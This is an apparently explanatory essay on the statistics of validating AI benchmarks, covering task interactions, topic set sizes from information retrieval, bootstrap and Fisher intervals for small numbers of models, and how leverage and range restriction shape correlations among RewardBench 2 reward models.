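Policy A is 4 points above the overall mean and Task 1 is 10 points easier than average, so A should score 74 on Task 1. It scores 79, which leaves 5 points for interaction and residual. The squares of all sixteen leftovers sum to 144. Dividing by (4 − 1)(4 − 1) = 9 gives a variance of 16 for interaction and residual together. The variance of the four policy means is 10, but 16/4 = 4 of that comes from the leftovers, so the variance of the model effects is 6. The same subtraction gives a variance of about 73 for the task effects, which do not affect the ranking because every policy takes the same tasks.

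Separating the interaction from the residual requires repeated evaluations. Suppose they show that 12 of the 16 is interaction and 4 is noise. If T is the number of tasks, the expected correlation between the policies' average scores on two independent sets of T tasks is

σ²_model / [σ²_model + (σ²_interaction + σ²_residual)/T].

If the claim is only about the same T tasks, the interaction counts as a real difference between policies, so the numerator also includes σ²_interaction/T.

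| Tasks | Correlation with a repeat on the same tasks | Correlation with results on new tasks | Pairs of policies in the same order on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 84% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 90% |

With four tasks, the ranking would barely change if the evaluation were repeated on the same tasks, but three in ten pairs of models would change order on four new tasks. Under the attenuation formula, a benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with the model effects and none with the interactions has an expected correlation with the average outcome of 0.42 for one task, 0.62 for four and 0.71 for ten.

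More tasks, like more votes, do not remove the luck of a single training run.

### How often do two search systems swap places?

Researchers in information retrieval have studied this problem the longest. Their equivalent of a task is a topic, a single search need with judgments of which documents are relevant. Sakai (2015) notes in *Topic set size design* that in 1975 the designers of an ideal test collection considered fewer than 75 topics "of no real value" and 250 "minimally acceptable". Typical collections today have 50 to 100.

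Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, examined how often comparisons between two systems give conflicting results. Gultekin, Golge and colleagues, in a handout on the paper, also titled *Evaluating evaluation measure stability*, explain that the method compares each pair of systems on 21 sets of 50 queries. The system that wins on more sets counts as the better one, and each set on which the other wins counts as an error. The results supported the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. The error rate was about twice as high when systems were scored by the share of relevant documents among the first 30 results as when they were scored by average precision, which accounts for where each relevant document appears in the list.

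In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) estimated how likely a conclusion was to reverse if the experiment used a different set of topics of the same size. They measured this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. The error rates were higher than they had expected.

Swap rates count contradictory conclusions but not real differences that a study misses. Sakai therefore calculates the number of topics from the required power. Let d be the true difference between two systems' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of their topic-by-topic differences. For 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of topics is approximately

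n = (2.80/d)² + 1.92.

The 2.80 is the same as in the formula for the number of models. For an effect of d = 0.5, conventionally called medium, the formula gives n = 33.3. An exact calculation gives 79.5 percent power with 33 topics and 80.8 percent with 34, so 34 topics are needed to reach 80 percent. A small effect of d = 0.2 requires about 200.

In the invented example, policies A and B differ by 3 points, and their task-by-task differences have a variance of 2 × 16 = 32. This gives d = 3/√32 ≈ 0.53, so we would need about 30 tasks to confirm that A is better than B on tasks of this kind.

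Roitero (2020), in *Cheap IR Evaluation*, applied Sakai's method to four TREC collections. For a 1999 collection with 50 topics, detecting a difference of 0.05 in mean average precision would require 304 topics, and a difference of 0.10 would require about 78. These figures are probably too high for comparing two systems on the same topics, because the variance estimate includes differences in topic difficulty, which cancel out in that comparison. The same approach would give 158 tasks instead of 30 in the invented example. Sakai describes the estimates as conservative and prefers too many topics to too few.

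Published recommendations range from 25 topics to several hundred, largely because the number needed depends on how similar the systems are. Roitero points out that the earlier studies compared less similar systems.

### Discriminative power

The discriminative power of a metric is its ability to find significant differences between systems. To measure it, researchers take a fixed set of systems and topics, test every pair of systems, and count the pairs that differ significantly. *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) did this by resampling, which also estimates how large a difference must be to reach significance. A later software package, described in Sakai's *Discpower*, uses a version of Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of pairs. Without that adjustment, testing all 66 pairs of twelve systems at the 5 percent level would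 produce about three false positives if the systems were equally good.

A metric can have high discriminative power without measuring the right thing. For example, a metric that gave higher scores to long documents might separate systems very reliably and still be useless. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (Chen and Sakai, 2023) treats discriminative power and agreement with users' satisfaction as separate questions.

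Zhou and colleagues calculated how many queries each of 13 metric configurations needs to detect a difference between two search systems. Their 12 systems, which search for places such as hotels and restaurants, combine four models with three choices of input features. For each of the 66 pairs of systems, they drew 300 random samples at each sample size from a pool of 5,000 queries and counted how often a test found a significant difference. The table shows five of the 13 configurations. RDQ is the paper's new metric, and rank-biased precision counts relevant results but gives less weight to those ranked lower.

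| Metric | Median power with 100 queries | Queries for 80% power (median pair) | Queries for a mean tau of 0.8 with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDQ, stricter version | 0.35 | 350 | 200 |
| Rank-biased precision (persistence 0.9) | 0.29 | 450 | 250 |
| NDCG, relevant or not | 0.23 | 475 | 300 |
| NDCG, grades from ranks | 0.21 | 750 | 400 |
| Mean average precision | 0.18 | 1,000 | 750 |

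Every metric reached a mean tau of 0.8 with fewer queries than it needed to detect a difference between the median pair. A ranking can therefore look fairly stable when the study has too few queries to confirm many of the differences in it. Information retrieval researchers also often use a higher tau threshold of 0.9.

The new metric's lead is less certain than the need for hundreds of queries. The version in the first row had the highest median power of 25 parameter settings, and nine of those settings did no better than rank-biased precision. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the lead may be mechanical, because RDQ produces fewer tied scores. Tau compares each metric's rankings with its own ranking over all 5,000 queries, so it measures consistency, not correctness.

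The kind of query mattered as much as the metric. Median power ranged from 0.30 to 0.59 with 100 queries that each had more than 20 valid answers, but never exceeded 0.12 with 100 queries that each had four to ten. A study can therefore gain more power from informative tasks than from a larger number of uninformative ones.

These figures do not transfer directly to language models. A topic is a single query, while an outcome task such as IFEval contains hundreds of prompts, so its score has much less noise. But adding more prompts of the same kind does not reduce the interaction between models and tasks. A model that is unusually good at following exact instructions will still have that advantage on a longer version of IFEval.

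### Why a small set with the right ranking can lack power

Evaluation would require much less work if a few well-chosen topics could reproduce the full ranking. *Fewer Topics?*, by Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues, describes a 2009 result that seems to suggest they can. In a TREC collection of 50 topics, the ranking from the best six had a tau above 0.8 with the ranking from all 50. Subsets of average quality needed 22 topics to do as well.

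There are almost 16 million ways to choose six topics from 50, and the researchers could search for the best six only because they already had the results of every system on every topic. Such a search also finds very bad subsets. In a collection with 1,153 topics, Roitero found a subset of about 500 whose ranking of the systems had a tau of zero with the ranking from all the topics. Later work found that the best subset for one group of systems may not suit another. Roitero also tried to find good subsets by grouping similar topics and taking one from each group, but the resulting subsets were only slightly better than random ones.

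Even the result for average subsets overstates how well a small number of topics works, because the 22 topics are among the 50 they are compared with. If all the systems were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the average over 22 topics would still have a correlation of √(22/50) = 0.66 with the average over all 50, or a tau of about 0.46. For 200 queries out of 5,000, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, the same calculation gives a tau of only 0.13.

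A subset with a high tau can still have little power because tau depends only on the order of the systems' averages, while significance also depends on the number of topics averaged. Suppose one system beats another with a t statistic of 4.0 over 50 topics, which is highly significant. Six topics with the same average difference and the same spread would rank the two systems correctly, but the t statistic would be 4.0 × √(6/50) = 1.39, below the 2.57 needed for significance with six topics.

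Roitero checked this by testing every pair of systems on subsets of the topics and on the full collections. About 55 to 70 percent of pairs differed significantly on the full set of topics. Small subsets missed many of these differences, although the best subsets missed fewer than random ones did. Small subsets rarely produced significant differences that the full set did not support, so they are usually more likely to give an inconclusive result than a wrong one.

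### What an average over tasks can conceal

A benchmark can predict some tasks better than others. In Malik and colleagues' best-of-N results, RewardBench 2 tracked performance on exact instruction-following and factual questions less well than on the other tasks. With their 113 reward models, correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 would be about four standard errors apart, so large gaps of this kind are credible.

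An average can hide even a complete failure on some tasks. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with each of seven tasks and no correlation with two others. Suppose also that the seven have nothing in common beyond what the benchmark measures, that the other two are unrelated to everything, and that scores vary equally on all nine. The correlation between the benchmark and the nine-task average is then

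(7 × 0.8)/√(7 + 42 × 0.64 + 2) = 0.93,

where 42 is the number of ordered pairs among the seven tasks and 0.64 is the correlation within each pair. Dropping the two unpredictable tasks would raise the result only to 0.96. A reader who saw only the 0.93 would have no reason to suspect that the benchmark says nothing about two of the nine tasks. Publishing the correlation for each task, with its interval, solves this problem at no extra cost.

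The average also depends on which tasks it includes and how much weight each one gets. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) studied the same issue among the prompts of four benchmarks. In its illustrative example, seven of a benchmark's 12 prompts are mathematical, so the model that is best at mathematics ranks first, but weighting the prompts differently puts another model first. On the real benchmarks, changing the weights moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

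They also shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among the prompts and found that the real results were more alike from prompt to prompt than the shuffled ones. This is weaker evidence than the changes in ranking, because shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between prompts. The test would therefore detect a pattern even if some prompts were just harder for every model, which would not affect the ranking.

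Related tasks add less information than unrelated ones. If the interactions of T tasks have an average correlation of c, the tasks provide about as much information as T/[1 + (T − 1)c] independent tasks. Ten mathematics tests with c = 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent tasks. To support claims about new kinds of work, a study should add different kinds of task before adding more of the same kind.

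All the calculations for new tasks assume that the tasks in the study are a random sample of the ones that matter, and no formula can correct for a biased choice. Roitero doubts that this assumption holds even for TREC, whose organisers choose topics partly because they have enough relevant documents. Ailem and colleagues argue that there is no single correct population of prompts for language models, because each application has its own.

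### Prompts that appear on both sides

Prompts that appear in both the benchmark and the outcome tasks inflate agreement, because a model that is unusually good on those prompts scores higher on both. For example, a reward model that judges some mathematics problems especially well will have higher accuracy on them and also pick better answers to them in best-of-N sampling, even if it is no better than other reward models on other problems.

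The variances from the four-policy example show how large the effect can be. Suppose the benchmark and the outcome each average ten tasks, S of which are the same, and each side uses fresh responses. The expected correlation is

[6 + 12S/100] / [6 + 16/10].

With no shared tasks, the correlation is 0.79. It rises to 0.87 with five shared tasks and to 0.95 with all ten. If both sides also reuse the same responses, they share the noise as well, and the correlation with five shared tasks is 0.89. If the models did not differ in general ability at all, reusing the responses for half the tasks would still produce a correlation of 0.5.

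Testing more models would only make the estimate of the inflated correlation more precise. The remedy is to remove shared prompts from either the benchmark or the outcome tasks and recalculate, or to check for overlap while building the benchmark, as Malik and colleagues did. Removing exact copies may not be enough. Ailem and colleagues found that models tend to perform similarly on prompts with similar meanings, although they attribute more of the similarity in performance to failures that the prompts have in common. A reworded problem can therefore introduce some of the same chance error into both scores.

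## How should bootstrap intervals be computed?

A bootstrap interval shows how much a correlation changes when researchers redraw the study's own data at random. It needs no formula for the standard error, so it also works for measures such as NDCG. For a study with one row of scores per model, the usual version, called the percentile bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw n rows at random from the study's n rows, with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all.
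2. Compute the correlation for the drawn rows.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95 percent interval.

The bootstrap resamples models, so each benchmark score stays paired with the same model's outcome. In the invented five-model study, where the correlation is 0.87, one resample might contain the first, fourth and fifth models once each and the second twice, which gives a correlation of 0.86. Another might contain the third model once and the fourth and fifth twice each, which gives 0.58.

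### Redrawing items, models or both

Each score in a row is an average over test items, such as response pairs, prompts or votes. Researchers can therefore resample the items, the models or both, and each choice gives intervals for a different kind of uncertainty.

| Redraw | Keep fixed | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Models | How the correlation for these models might differ with other items of the same kind |
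| Models | Items | How the correlation on these items might differ with other models of the same kind |
| Models and items | Nothing | How the correlation might differ with other models and other items |

In Frick and colleagues' study of nine reward models, the width of the interval depends heavily on whether we treat the models as fixed or as a sample. Accuracy on human preferences has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena Scores. If the models stay fixed and only the response pairs and votes vary, the standard errors given earlier imply an interval of about 0.56 to 0.86. Fisher's interval, which treats the models as a sample, runs from 0.08 to 0.93.

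*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, redraws only the items to test whether shortened benchmarks rank language models consistently. It draws 100 random sets of questions, ranks the same models on each set and averages Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. The average across three subject areas was 0.69, which means that two sets of questions put about 85 percent of model pairs in the same order. This measures how repeatable the ranking of those models is, but does not account for how the results might differ with other models.

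Scoring more items narrows a bootstrap interval that resamples items. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) showed this by computing automatic scores on the whole test set, including documents that no human had judged. The number of systems stayed the same, so the interval narrowed because each system's score was more precise.

### What happened with summarisation metrics

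In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) compared the three versions on metrics that score automatic summaries. They used three collections of human ratings, covering 16, 25 and 58 summarisation systems. For each collection, they split the systems and the input documents into random halves, computed a 95 percent interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other half. The table shows how often it did over 1,000 splits, for the system-level Pearson correlation between human ratings and QAEval, a metric based on answering questions about the summary.

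| Interval | 16 systems (8 per half) | 25 systems (about 12 per half) | 58 systems (29 per half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw inputs | 70% | 68% | 58% |
| Redraw systems | 81% | 80% | 76% |
| Redraw both | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| Fisher's formula | 87% | 85% | 72% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend redrawing both, because those percentages are closest to 95. However, a confidence interval should contain the true correlation, and the correlation in the other half is just another noisy estimate of it. If the two halves are equally noisy, the difference between their correlations has √2 times the standard error of either one. A correct 95 percent interval would then contain the other half's correlation only about 83 percent of the time.

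Judged against 83 percent, the intervals from redrawing only inputs are too narrow in all three collections. Redrawing both systems and inputs gives intervals that are about right with 29 systems per half but too wide with eight. Fisher's formula works well in the two smaller collections and badly in the largest. The very wide intervals are better suited to predicting the correlation that a second study of the same size would find.

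Redrawing both systems and inputs probably gives such wide intervals because it counts some noise twice. A system's measured score depends partly on which inputs it happened to receive, so redrawing systems already captures part of the noise from the inputs. Redrawing the inputs then adds that noise again.

Deutsch and colleagues applied this method to the full collections and got wide intervals. For ROUGE-2, a metric that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, the interval for Kendall's tau was 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. The second interval means that ROUGE-2 might put 9 to 54 percent of system pairs in the wrong order. They doubt that the true value lies at either extreme, but because the interval includes zero, they could not rule out that ROUGE-2 orders systems no better than chance.

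### Can a thousand response pairs make up for having six models?

*Personalized RewardBench* measures outcomes for only six reward models and defends this number with 95 percent Wilson intervals for their accuracies. A Wilson interval is a standard interval for a proportion. For an accuracy p on n response pairs, with z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

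InternLM2-7B, for example, has an accuracy of 0.661 on the 767 arts questions, with an interval of 0.627 to 0.694. The other intervals are also roughly plus or minus 0.03. The paper concludes that the rankings are "statistically robust rather than artifacts of random variation".

The intervals show that the six benchmark scores are fairly precise. They measure the same uncertainty as redrawing items with the models fixed, but they do not fully determine how the models rank. Skywork-8B has an accuracy of 0.667 on the arts questions, with an interval of 0.633 to 0.700 that overlaps the other model's, so either model could be better there. The overlap does not prove a tie, because both models judged the same pairs and a paired comparison, which the paper does not report, would be more precise. The paper also gives no intervals for the outcome scores.

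Measuring six models' scores precisely cannot establish that a seventh would fit the pattern. Spearman's rho between the benchmark and best-of-N is 0.26 across the six reward models. Adding a seventh that ranked first on the benchmark would lower rho to −0.21 if it ranked last in best-of-N, or raise it to 0.54 if it ranked first. With a million response pairs per model, the Wilson intervals would be very narrow, but adding the seventh model could still change rho by the same amount.

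### RehearsalBench: 12 models and 33 real changes

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, November 2026) reports a more careful validation. Its benchmark asks language models to forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank contact centres, such as adding evening staff or an AI voice agent. The researchers ranked 12 models on the benchmark, then on how well they forecast the effects of 33 real organisational changes, disguised so the models were less likely to recognise them. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92.

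A permutation test that shuffled the models' real-change scores 10,000 times gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0002, which is strong evidence that the two rankings are related. But every shuffle uses scores from the same 33 changes, so the p-value does not measure how much the result depends on particular changes. Two of the changes came from a US bank, and leaving them out raised the sum of squared rank differences from about 23 to about 77 and lowered rho to 0.73.

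The 95 percent bootstrap interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92. Siddiqui and Perera redrew the real changes 2,000 times but kept the models and their benchmark ranking fixed, so they state that the interval leaves out uncertainty in the benchmark scores. About one draw in eight would contain neither of the bank changes, which helps explain why the lower end is so far below 0.92.

The interval's upper end equals the observed correlation of 0.92. They attribute this to rho being close to its maximum. Redrawing the changes also adds noise to scores that are already noisy, and noise lowers a correlation on average. The true correlation could therefore be higher than 0.92.

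If the 12 models are the sample instead, Bonett and Wright's formula gives an interval of 0.67 to 0.98. This is probably too narrow, since ten of the 12 share a developer with another model in the study. The researchers already redraw the 14 simulated banks to put intervals on the benchmark scores, so they could also have computed a broader bootstrap interval by redrawing banks, real changes and models together.

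They fixed their main criteria before running the benchmark. These required a rho of at least 0.6, a bootstrap interval above 0, and a rho of at least 0.4 after leaving out any one model or any one source of changes. The results met all of them, and leaving out a single model never lowered rho below 0.90. They disclose that they settled on the final set of 33 changes after seeing the benchmark results.

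The study also reports a weaker result, a p-value of 0.07 from a test of whether the models' scores on the real changes differed from one another at all. The models ranked fourth to eighth on those changes were so close that their order could easily have been different. The study therefore gives good evidence that the benchmark separates strong forecasters from weak ones, but much less evidence about the order in the middle.

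### Why the bootstrap fails with very few models

The five-model study has only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible bootstrap draws, all equally likely, so every one can be listed. In 300 draws, only two different models appear, so the points lie on a straight line and the correlation is exactly 1 or −1. Another 150 draws contain only the first, third and fifth models, whose points also lie on a straight line.

The correlation is exactly 1 in 390 draws and exactly −1 in 60. It is undefined in the five draws that repeat a single model, and at least 0.58 in all the others. The percentile interval therefore runs from 0.58 to 1.00, while Fisher's runs from −0.07 to 0.99 and the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.08. The bootstrap makes an inconclusive study look decisive because it can only resample the same five models, which mostly follow a positive trend.

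Resampling models with replacement causes a further problem for rank correlations. Suppose a benchmark puts six models in exactly the right order. Every bootstrap draw is then also in the right order, so Spearman's rho and tau-b equal 1 whenever they can be computed, and their intervals have zero width. Tau-a counts two copies of the same model as a tie, so it reaches 1 only if a draw contains all six models, which happens in 1.5 percent of draws. The upper end of its 95 percent interval is therefore 0.93, which excludes the observed value of 1.

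Kiriliouk, Segers and Tsukahara (2019), in *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas*, avoid these ties with a smoothed bootstrap, which draws new positions at random from around a model's ranks instead of copying them exactly. The method worked fairly well in their simulations, but they tested intervals only on samples of 40 or more data points. The smoothing also multiplies the underlying rho by (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.95 with 40 data points but only 0.80 with nine. The method is therefore a poor fit for most meta-evaluations.

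### How often do the intervals contain the true correlation?

Two simulation studies measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true correlation, with samples as small as ten. *Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (Tsagris, Elmatzoglou and Frangos, 2015) simulated counts, which are not normally distributed. *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* (Humphreys, Puth and colleagues, 2018) simulated normal data. The table gives the range of coverage for 95 percent intervals around Pearson's r, over true correlations from 0.25 to 0.9 in the first study and from 0 to 0.9 in the second.

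| Interval | Counts, n = 10 | Counts, n = 20 | Normal data, n = 10 | Normal data, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bootstrap | 73–78% | 81–84% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Percentile bootstrap | 89–92% | 91–92% | Not tested | Not tested |
| BCa bootstrap | 92–94% | 92–94% | 92–96% | 92–93% |
| Fisher | 93–95% | 92–94% | 95–96% | 93–95% |

The basic bootstrap does worst because it reflects the percentile interval around the observed correlation, which puts the longer side in the wrong direction. If the observed correlation is 0.90 and the percentile interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98, the basic interval runs from 0.82 to 1.20, which is impossible for a correlation.

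With ten data points, the percentile interval misses the true value about twice as often as it should. Neither study tested smaller samples, but the five-model example suggests that coverage gets worse as samples shrink below ten.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses the same draws but moves the percentiles. It estimates bias from the share of draws that fall below the observed correlation, and skewness from how the correlation changes when each data point is left out in turn. This improves coverage with ten data points but helps little with five. In the five-model study, no draw has a correlation between −1 and 0.58, so moving the percentile cannot produce a lower limit near Fisher's −0.07.

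Fisher's interval did as well as BCa or better in most of these simulations, and Tsagris and colleagues recommend it because it is also simpler. For rank correlations, *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) found that Fisher's transformation improved coverage in small samples with strong correlations. But with severely non-normal scores, the coverage of a 95 percent Fisher interval can fall as low as 68 percent.

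A bootstrap can help detect outliers that distort a correlation. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* describes an example with 17 data points and a correlation of 0.49. Fisher's interval was 0.01 to 0.79, but outliers widened the bootstrap interval to −0.19 to 0.87. A large difference between the two intervals is a reason to look at the scatter plot. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a single outlier, InternLM2-1.8B, changes Pearson's r for best-of-N from 0.91 to −0.27. A third of bootstrap draws would leave that model out, so an interval based on redrawn models would be extremely wide.

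### Which method to use below about 15 models

For most studies with fewer than 15 models, the best default is Fisher's interval, or Bonett and Wright's version of it for rank correlations. With fewer than ten models, even these intervals are rough. Neither works if the observed correlation is exactly 1, because its transformed value is infinite.

A permutation test is useful alongside the interval because it does not assume normal scores. In simulations by Humphreys and colleagues, it wrongly found a correlation in 5.9 percent of samples of ten, close to the intended 5 percent. For a true correlation of 0.7, its power was 65 percent, similar to the 69 percent for Fisher's method. But it tests only whether the benchmark and the outcome are related, not how strongly.

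A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, a statement of which correlations were plausible before the study. For Frick and colleagues' main correlation of 0.77 with nine models, suppose the prior is a normal distribution on Fisher's z scale, centred on a correlation of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes correlations from about −0.4 to 0.9 plausible. The 95 percent Bayesian interval is then 0.21 to 0.90, with a central estimate of 0.68, compared with Fisher's interval of 0.22 to 0.95.

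In this calculation, the nine models have a weight of n − 3 = 6 and the prior has a weight of 1/0.5² = 4, so the prior contributes 40 percent of the information. That is reasonable if earlier studies of similar benchmarks support the prior. Otherwise, the result depends heavily on the researchers' expectations. Researchers who use this method should therefore state their prior in advance and report the interval under at least one other prior.

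Researchers should also recompute the correlation with each model left out in turn. For the nine reward models, the correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and Arena Score falls to 0.55 without Athene-RM-70B and rises to 0.82 without Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B. These values show which models the result depends on, but their range is not a confidence interval, since it only reflects the effect of removing one model.

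The bootstrap is still useful in small studies for measuring noise from prompts, votes or tasks, which are usually far more numerous than models. Researchers should then state that the interval applies only to the models tested. If the benchmark and the outcome use separate prompts, researchers should resample each set separately. If both use the same prompts, they should use the same resampled prompts for both, so that the interval accounts for any noise the two share. With ten or more models, a BCa interval from resampling the models is a reasonable check on Fisher's interval.

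## Can the choice of models create or hide a correlation?

The choice of models can change the sign of a correlation, as it does with the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO. Across all 17, RewardBench 2 scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with the quality of the trained policies. The researchers deliberately made three of the reward models weak, and without those three the correlation is −0.72.

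### The benchmark and the 17 reward models

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. They cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus (answering the question that was asked) and ties. In the first five, a reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and is correct if the good one scores highest, so random scoring gets 25 percent. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over the others. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

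Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). The 17 in the PPO experiment come from this set. Every PPO run used Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as the initial policy and took its prompts from the Tulu preference data.

Nine reward models are strong and match the policy. They start from Tulu 3 8B, either the same version as the policy or a later one, and their training data include the Tulu preferences. The three weak ones also match the policy, but the researchers flipped the labels in their training data, so the worse response counted as the better one. The other five are mismatched. Three start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, and two were trained only on the Skywork preference data, which has different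 prompts.

| No. | Group | Starting model | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, matched | Tulu RL | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Strong, matched | Tulu SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Strong, matched | Tulu RL | Both | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Strong, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Strong, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
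| 6 | Strong, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Strong, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Strong, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Strong, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Weak, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Weak, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Weak, matched | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
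| 13 | Mismatched | Llama Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Mismatched | Llama Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Mismatched | Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Mismatched | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Mismatched | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

A second table in the same appendix gives benchmark scores that differ by up to 0.6 points, which is too little to affect what follows.

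Model 12 scores far below the 25 percent expected from random scoring because it learned to prefer bad responses, and PPO with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Model 11 scores close to random, and PPO with it barely changed the policy's score.

These rows give the following Pearson correlations with the benchmark score:

| Reward models included | Number | r with PPO | r with best-of-N |
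|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| All except Model 12 | 16 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| All except the three weak ones | 14 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| All matched | 12 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Strong and matched | 9 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| Mismatched | 5 | −0.94 | 0.97 |

### Leverage: how one model can supply the correlation

The numerator of Pearson's r adds up one product per model, which is the model's distance from the average benchmark score times its distance from the average PPO score. Model 12 is 50.5 points below average on the benchmark and 19.1 below on PPO, so its product is 966. That is 86 percent of the total for all 17 models, 1,118.

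Statisticians measure a model's potential to do this by its leverage, which depends only on the benchmark scores:

leverage = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

Model 12 has a leverage of 0.54, compared with an average of 2/17 = 0.12 across the 17 models. Removing it lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.21, which is outside the 95% Fisher interval around 0.72 (0.36 to 0.89).

A high-leverage model does not always distort the correlation. Among the 12 matched reward models, the correlation is 0.88 with or without Model 12, because Models 10 and 11 also have lower scores and worse policies. Removing Model 11 as well lowers the correlation to 0.65, and removing Model 10 too lowers it to −0.26.

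Spearman's rho, which limits the influence of an extreme model, is −0.04 over all 17. Counting pairs shows where the benchmark succeeds and where it fails:

| Pair of reward models | Pairs | In the right order |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is weak | 45 | 42 |
| Both strong and matched | 36 | 13 |
| One strong and matched, one mismatched | 45 | 4 |
| Both mismatched | 10 | 0 |

In total, the benchmark orders 59 of 136 pairs correctly, or 43 percent. That is below the 50 percent expected by chance, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.72.

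### Range restriction: how similar models can hide a correlation

A correlation compares the trend across models with the scatter around it. If a study includes only models of similar quality, the trend has less room to show while the scatter stays the same. Suppose the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, and selecting models shrinks the standard deviation of their benchmark scores to a fraction u of what it was. The correlation then becomes

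r·u/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

Halving the spread of the models' benchmark scores lowers a correlation of 0.8 to 0.55. Conversely, adding very good or very bad models raises the correlation, even if the benchmark is no better at telling ordinary models apart.

Benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 19.2 points across the 12 matched reward models and 5.9 points across the nine strong ones. With the ratio of these, u, at 0.31, the formula predicts that the correlation will fall from 0.88 to about 0.51. The observed correlation is −0.26, so range restriction probably explains only part of the drop.

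The rest seems to come from a relationship that flattens out among the stronger models. A straight line fitted to the 12 matched models rises by 0.30 PPO points per benchmark point. The nine strong models span 18.7 benchmark points, so their policies should differ by up to about 5.5 PPO points. A line fitted without Model 12 still predicts a difference of 2.5 points. But all nine policies lie within 1.2 points of one another, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the nine has a slightly better policy than the one with the highest.

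Differences this small could be noise between training runs, as estimated earlier, so the correlation of −0.26 (interval −0.79 to 0.49) is not evidence that better benchmark scores lead to worse downstream outcomes.

### Mixed groups

Across the 14 reward models that are not weak, benchmark and PPO scores have a correlation of −0.72, but 83 percent of the covariance comes from the difference between two groups. The five mismatched models average 69.4 on the benchmark and 56.4 on PPO, while the nine matched models average 60.6 and 60.1. Pooling the groups therefore produces a downward trend even if the two scores are unrelated within each group.

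The correlation of −0.94 among the five mismatched models arises in a similar way. The three built on Llama Instruct have higher benchmark scores and worse policies than the two trained only on Skywork data, and this gap accounts for 78 percent of the products.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives a rough signal of PPO performance at low scores, but that PPO results level off for scores from 49.8 to 68.5. They also conclude that a mismatch between reward model and policy lowers performance at any score. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

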